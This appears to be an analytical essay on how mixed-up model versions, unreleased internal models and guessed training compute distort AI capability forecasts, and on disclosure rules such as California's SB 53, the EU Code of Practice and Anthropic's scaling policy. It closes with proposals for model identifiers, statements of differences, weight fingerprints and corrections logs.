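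METR looked for an acceleration over a longer period and had access to the unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR attributed the difference to including newer, unreleased models.

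thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models matter more than this small difference suggests. With only the public models, one could still claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. With the internal models included, thezvi thinks that claim fails.

Three more models above the old line make a single jump less likely, but METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the earlier estimate. Some of the difference could also come from how the models are dated. If a chart dates released models by their release and internal models by the end of training, the internal models will appear ahead of the trend even if nothing has accelerated. In the example with a constant six-month delay, they would be 7.5 points above the line.

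METR also relied on evidence other than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the dates.

### One name, two models

The two o3s show how a shared name can distort a trend. Epoch AI's data table gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the first o3, and a version release date of 16 April 2025, when it released the second. The index score of 147.1 belongs to the second. The November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which scored 129.3, also has two dates, because its publication date is that of the original GPT-4o in May. The apparent growth between these two scores depends heavily on which dates a forecaster uses:

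| Date for GPT-4o | Date for o3 | Time between | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version release | Version release | 147 days | 44 points a year |
| First publication | First publication | 221 days | 29 points a year |
| Version release | First publication | 30 days | 217 points a year |

The absurd result in the last row comes from treating the o3 that OpenAI announced in December as the o3 that Epoch scored. A line through many models would move much less, but the point for o3 would still be almost four months too early.

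Scores can be mixed up as well as dates. For each benchmark, Epoch AI's index uses a model's highest score at any reasoning effort or from any provider. If Epoch pooled the December and April versions of o3, the index could combine the December version's ARC-AGI result with the April version's results on all other benchmarks, and the combined results would belong to no real model. Epoch prevents this by pooling only versions with the same name and release day.

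This rule separates the two o3s but may not separate every pair of versions. The data table includes a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the same name, release date and index score as the released one. The two may well have had the same weights, but if they didn't, some of the scores behind the released model's index could have come from the pre-release version.

Most unreleased models don't get an index score. Epoch drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, and a developer can easily publish fewer than that for a model it isn't selling. For example, the data table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "Unreleased", with no index score.

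METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR can stand behind the number. It warns readers not to treat the series of estimates as a complete record of the most capable models. Testing takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but it added one for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which was public only in the sense that Anthropic had announced it.

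*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistician's blog post, discusses an earlier forecast based on Anthropic's index. That forecast put Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 5.5 hours, meaning it would succeed four times out of five on tasks of that length. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, and some readers concluded that Mythos was less of an advance than expected. But the post points out that METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the index score came from the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The forecast could still have been right about the launched model, which METR had not tested.

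In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) plots the early and April versions separately and finds that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tests, while the April one was about seven months ahead of the trend. Some people who disagreed about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 were therefore talking about different models.

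### Guessing the compute

Developers usually keep training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from prices, speed, chip supply and guesses about which base model a product uses. In April 2025, before GPT-5 came out, the AI Futures Project forecast that OpenAI would spend about $2 billion on compute for it. That would buy around 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times GPT-4's compute, for pretraining and post-training combined.

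Later estimates were much lower. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, guessed from GPT-5's cost and speed that it was the size of GPT-4.1. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch believes that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch's data table lists GPT-5's total compute as 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked "Speculative", which is about a fifteenth of the AI Futures Project's figure.

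OpenAI provided better evidence in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

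GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than GPT-4's, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, OpenAI probably didn't build it, or presumably GPT-5, on GPT-4.5. This counts against the AI Futures Project's guess that the base would be GPT-4.5 or a model of similar size. The loss isn't enough to work out the compute, since better data and methods also lower it.

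A published loss can also help identify an unnamed model. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's major mathematical results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That figure is a more specific description than "internal", but outsiders can't compare it with a loss from Anthropic because the companies measure loss on different text.

Anthropic replied in December, when Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

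Misidentifying the model a report describes changes estimates of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Forecasters can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods.

Suppose that matching GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods would have taken 100 times GPT-4's compute. The 100 is invented, but the two compute figures in the table are actual estimates. The AI Futures Project's comparison implies the GPT-4 figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The models came out 2.4 years apart.

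| Estimate of GPT-5's compute | Increase over GPT-4 | Left for better methods | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 50 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 times | 30 times | 4.1 times |

Overestimating the newer model's compute makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Overestimating the older model's compute has the opposite effect, and if a forecaster overestimates both by the same factor, the errors cancel. Kaplan's statement is about models from 2026, so if outsiders estimated the compute of earlier Claude models more accurately, they have probably underestimated Anthropic's recent algorithmic progress.

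The two rows also lead to different forecasts. If the first is right, most of the improvement came from compute, so a chip shortage would slow progress severely. If the second is right, progress could continue at a good pace with little growth in compute.

Even an exact figure for pretraining compute would not account for what happens after pretraining. According to IT之家, Kaplan found almost the same pretraining loss for both models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Anthropic's index they scored 130, 133 and 140. The three may have had the same or similar base models, so a forecaster who plotted scores against pretraining compute could see three quite different scores at nearly the same compute.

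### "Announced" or "publicly available"

A forecasting question needs a rule for deciding its answer, and the answer can depend on whether that rule counts unreleased models. In 2022 Paul Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Under their wording, the AI had to be made before the contest, but its developer didn't have to release it.

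OpenAI's unreleased Olympiad model of July 2025 satisfies the wording that Christiano and Yudkowsky chose. Its gold-medal score would not have counted under a rule limited to publicly available models. Their rule is hard to check because only the developer knows when it finished training the model. A rule based on release is easier to check, but its result depends on companies' product decisions as well as on what their models can do.

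After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the writer Benjamin Todd said in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he expected its 80% time horizon to be around six hours, and called this a key thing to watch. METR's figure for an early version was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half that. There was no figure for the launched version, so his forecast couldn't be checked against it. A forecasting question about "the best publicly available model" wouldn't have covered either version.

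A good resolution rule would state whether an announcement is enough, or whether partners or the general public must have access. It would specify whose measurement counts, at what reasoning effort, and what happens if the tested version differs from the released one. It should also cover missing measurements, because a question that relies on METR's page could otherwise resolve "no" merely because METR hadn't tested the model in time.

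### Do the errors cancel out?

These errors may have little effect on a trend fitted to many models. Todd made a version of this argument about Mythos, writing that one data point has little effect on the best-guess trend. AISI's results support it. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

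The reply is correct about random errors over long periods. Suppose release delays vary randomly with a standard deviation of two months. The slope would typically be off by about 2.5% for 20 models spread evenly over five years, but by about 21% for five models over one year. Forecasters looking for a recent acceleration are closer to the second case.

Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. Developers might shorten their delays year by year, or outsiders might overestimate the compute of every new model. Dropping one model at a time, as AISI did, wouldn't reveal either problem. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, a much bigger change than dropping any single model produced.

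In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most of the errors were in the same direction, so they can't be relied on to cancel out.

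It is hard to say how much unidentified models contributed to forecasting errors. Company leaders know about their internal models, which may be why their forecasts were higher, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue comes from products people can buy, so confusion over unreleased models probably does not explain that miss.

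Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. The two o3 scores differed by only about 15 points, so starting from the wrong one wouldn't explain a 62-point miss. Part of the miss could come from a difference between versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version, and rescales scores on it so that 57% counts as full marks. If Todd's forecast was for that version, 32% would correspond to about 56% on a corrected one, and the miss would shrink to 38 points.

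Todd's scoring compares forecasts with outcomes, so it can't show whether progress really accelerated, forecasters were too cautious, information about internal models arrived late, or compute estimates were wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require rerunning the old forecasts with the scores, training dates and compute of every model that existed when the forecasts were made. METR had much of this information for Anthropic, but no outsider has published a similar comparison across the leading developers.

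## Rules on naming the model a report describes

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a template developers can use to identify the model in a report. The card's first section has fields for the model's date and version, and the version field should explain how the model differs from earlier ones. Filling in these fields carefully would have prevented much of the confusion over text-davinci-002 and o3. But model cards are voluntary, and the template is designed for cases where all the results come from the version on the card.

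Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose, with one point per question. The 2023 edition gave points for publishing a versioning policy and a log of changes. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

One of the 2025 questions is about which models a developer used to generate training data. The sample answer names "an early checkpoint of our current flagship model", so a full answer could reveal links between released and unreleased models. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic scored zero on this question because it considers the information proprietary. The first 18 points all concern training data. Anthropic earned three of them and gave the same reason for 11 of the 15 it missed.

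### When California requires a report

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

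The law leaves companies to define "substantially modified." A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports but don't need a framework, so the term has no definition for them.

The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require an identifier for the model or a statement of which checkpoint produced the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 documents, which mixed results from at least six versions, would probably have met these requirements. The law does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

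SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns little from them. Anthropic may have told the state more about Model 2 than it published.

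The compute threshold may be the biggest gap in the rules. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. If Anthropic's compute figure includes post-training, SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports for those models, though the company publishes system cards anyway. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition that sets the threshold.

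Two other states have since copied California's approach. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and requires the same transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. From 2028, it also requires annual audits by independent third parties, and developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). An auditor could check which checkpoint a company tested, but the Act requires an opinion on compliance, and the duties it lists don't include naming the checkpoint. A U.S. House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities,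 according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### One model with many versions in the EU

European rules count models differently from this reference, which treats different weights as different models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model begins with its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever the same provider later does to it. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

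By this definition, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would be one model. An outsider can't tell whether the two o3s are one model or two without knowing which base models they were built on. They would be one if OpenAI built both on GPT-4o, but two if it pretrained GPT-4.1 separately and built the released o3 on that.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act, partly makes up for this by covering model versions. Its safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, apply to the most advanced models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes every version on the market "and/or used", including how their risks and safeguards differ.

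| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report due | When the developer deploys the model, or before | Before the provider places the model on the market |
| New report or update due | When the developer deploys a "substantially modified" version | When a change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
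| Examples of such changes | None in the law | More post-training, new tools, more computation per answer |
| Models used only internally | Confidential risk summaries to the state | Unclear |
| Who gets the full report | The public, with redactions | The AI Office |

The EU's examples include configuration changes, such as new tools, which a company in California might not count as modifying the model. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. But the public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

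The *Model Documentation Form*, a separate part of the Code, comes closest to a rule on naming. It has fields for a unique identifier, a list of public versions and the models from which this one was made. It also has a field for evidence of authenticity, which can be a fingerprint of the files if the provider distributes them, or a web address if it sells access. A web address is poor evidence because the provider can change the model behind it, as OpenAI did with "gpt-4o". The list of parent models includes only those already on the market, so a provider can omit an unreleased parent. Companies that build on the model receive some of this information, but authorities have to request it and the provider doesn't have to publish any of it.

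It is unclear whether EU law covers a model like Model 2. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to write code and generate data, which could fit either description. The Act mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service, which is one argument against coverage. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* finds this argument unpersuasive because companies normally build an internal model into a larger system before their staff use it, which arguably brings it under the Act.

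The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on talks with companies and expects the talks to continue.

### Did Anthropic report on Mythos too late?

Companies also write their own reporting rules. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest Risk Report. The discussion was due when Anthropic publicly deployed a model it determined was "significantly more capable" than those in the report, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

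Anthropic published its discussion of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after staff began using the model and several weeks after some partners did. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic's system card cited that rule to explain why the company was publishing the discussion, which suggests that Anthropic considered the April release public. That release was also limited to selected organisations, so according to the post, there was no principled reason to exclude the earlier release to partners.

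The critic was less sure about the 30-day rule. The earliest possible deadline was in late March, 30 days after staff got access. But the 30 days start when Anthropic "determines" that the model poses significant additional risk, and the policy doesn't set a date for that decision. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves it unclear whether the increase was significant.

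Nobody replied for Anthropic in the thread. One commenter thought "public deployment" naturally meant that the general public could use the model, in which case neither rule on timing had been clearly broken. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier plan or document. Another commenter dismissed this defence and said that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments.

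The critic has the better argument about the partners, because Anthropic's card treats a limited release as public. But the policy never defined the term, so calling it a clear violation would go too far. SB 53's definition of "deploy" would have narrowed the question to whether the early partners had access mainly to evaluate the model. Anthropic reworded the 30-day rule in version 3.1, on 2 April, to compare internal models with those in a prior Risk Report. According to the post, the new wording still left "significant" undefined.

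### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can check claims that the public can't. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

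METR's November assessment shows how an outside assessor can help. Despite Anthropic's redactions, the public version included a training date for Model 2, which the company's own risk report had left out. An assessor can also confirm that a company tested the model it described. Readers then have to trust the assessor instead of the company, but they have better reason to because the assessor doesn't sell the model.

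### Four measures

Developers could make their reports easier to interpret in four ways.

The proposed rules include a permanent public identifier for every model that a report mentions. Each identifier would belong to one set of weights, and the developer would never reuse it, even after retiring the model. The rules also include a statement of how the tested version differs from the released one, and a public log of corrections with the date, the old text and the reason for each change.

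The third measure, a cryptographic fingerprint, needs more explanation. It works as follows:

1. The developer saves the model's weights as a file in an agreed format.
2. A program called a hash function reads the whole file and calculates a short code. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file.
3. The developer publishes the code with its test results.
4. Anyone who later has the file can run the same function. If the codes match, the file is almost certainly identical.

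Changing a single weight in a model file gives it a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. It also doesn't show how similar two models are, since a trivial edit and a new pretraining run both produce an unrelated fingerprint. Saving the same weights in another format changes the fingerprint too, so the format has to be agreed in advance. A fingerprint also can't prove that a company's API is running that file.

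The table shows what each measure would have revealed in four of the earlier cases, if the developer had applied it honestly.

| | Identifier | Statement of differences | Fingerprint | Corrections log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | It was not the InstructGPT model in the paper | OpenAI had left out reinforcement learning and used a newer base model | Nothing beyond the identifier | Little, until OpenAI acknowledged the confusion |
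| o3 | The December and April models were different | The new model had different training and less computation | Proof that the weights had changed, if the codes were genuine | A note on the December scores that they belonged to another model |
| Llama 4 Maverick | The leaderboard model was not the download | Meta had tuned the leaderboard model for human votes | A mismatch that anyone with the download could check | A note beside the 1417 score |
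| Model 2 | Whether later reports and charts refer to the same model | Its relation to Mythos 5, if the rule covers unreleased models | Whether a later release has identical weights | Nothing, as far as is known |

The statement of differences would have helped most with the first three. With it, janus would not have blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's habits, and ARC Prize would not have had to ask OpenAI whether the released o3 was the model it had tested.

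Disclosures such as OpenAI's side note on InstructGPT and Meta's "experimental" label were too vague to help. A useful rule would require developers to state whether the tested and released versions came from the same base model, which stages of post-training they added or omitted, whether they tuned the tested version for the benchmark, and whether customers could buy the tested configuration.

The identifier matters more for Model 2, because there is no released version to compare it with. With shared identifiers, readers could quickly match METR's list of Anthropic's unreleased models to the company's December charts, instead of trying to reconcile conflicting dates. The identifier alone wouldn't show whether Mythos 5.1 descends from Model 2, so Anthropic would also have to name the parent model.

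A fingerprint is most useful for open weights. Anyone could have downloaded Maverick, calculated its fingerprint and found that it didn't match the leaderboard model's. For a closed model, readers would have to trust that the developer had published the right fingerprint, although an embedded assessor could check it. The corrections log helps least with these four cases, because the developers mostly left out information instead of publishing errors and fixing them. It would have helped much more with GPT-6 Astra's changing launch scores.

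### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers can object that these disclosures would help competitors. That objection is weak for identifiers and fingerprints, which reveal nothing about how a model works. Identifiers shouldn't be consecutive numbers, however, because rivals could then estimate how many models a company trains. Naming the base model is more sensitive because it would show whether a company had paid for a new pretraining run. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published pretraining losses in late 2026, so companies evidently don't regard all such information as too sensitive to share. Where secrecy is justified, SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise by letting developers redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

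Publishing a fingerprint of a powerful unreleased model carries two security risks. Thieves could learn that the model exists, and the fingerprint would help a buyer check that stolen weights were genuine. The fingerprint adds little to the first risk if the developer has already described the model in a report. To reduce the second, the developer could combine the fingerprint with a secret random number and publish only the hash of both. Revealing the number later would prove which model the developer had meant. Until then, a buyer couldn't use the hash to check a stolen file, but readers also couldn't tell whether two reports described the same weights.

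The rules seem to require little extra work if they cover only models in published reports. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a program that reads one gigabyte a second would fingerprint it in about 33 minutes. Companies that follow the EU Code should already keep an internal register of every place where they store unreleased weights. Staff would need more time to write the statement of differences, but they already need most of that information to interpret their own tests. Extending the rules to every checkpoint would take far more work and give readers little useful information.

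The most serious objection may be that developers would respond by mentioning fewer models. Anthropic chose how much to say about Model 2, and a rule that required extra work for each model in a report would give it a reason to say less. To avoid this, a law could base the duty on how a company uses a model, as California already does with its summaries of internal risk. The state could publish the model identifiers in those summaries and keep the assessments confidential, but the legislature would first have to change the secrecy rules in SB 53.
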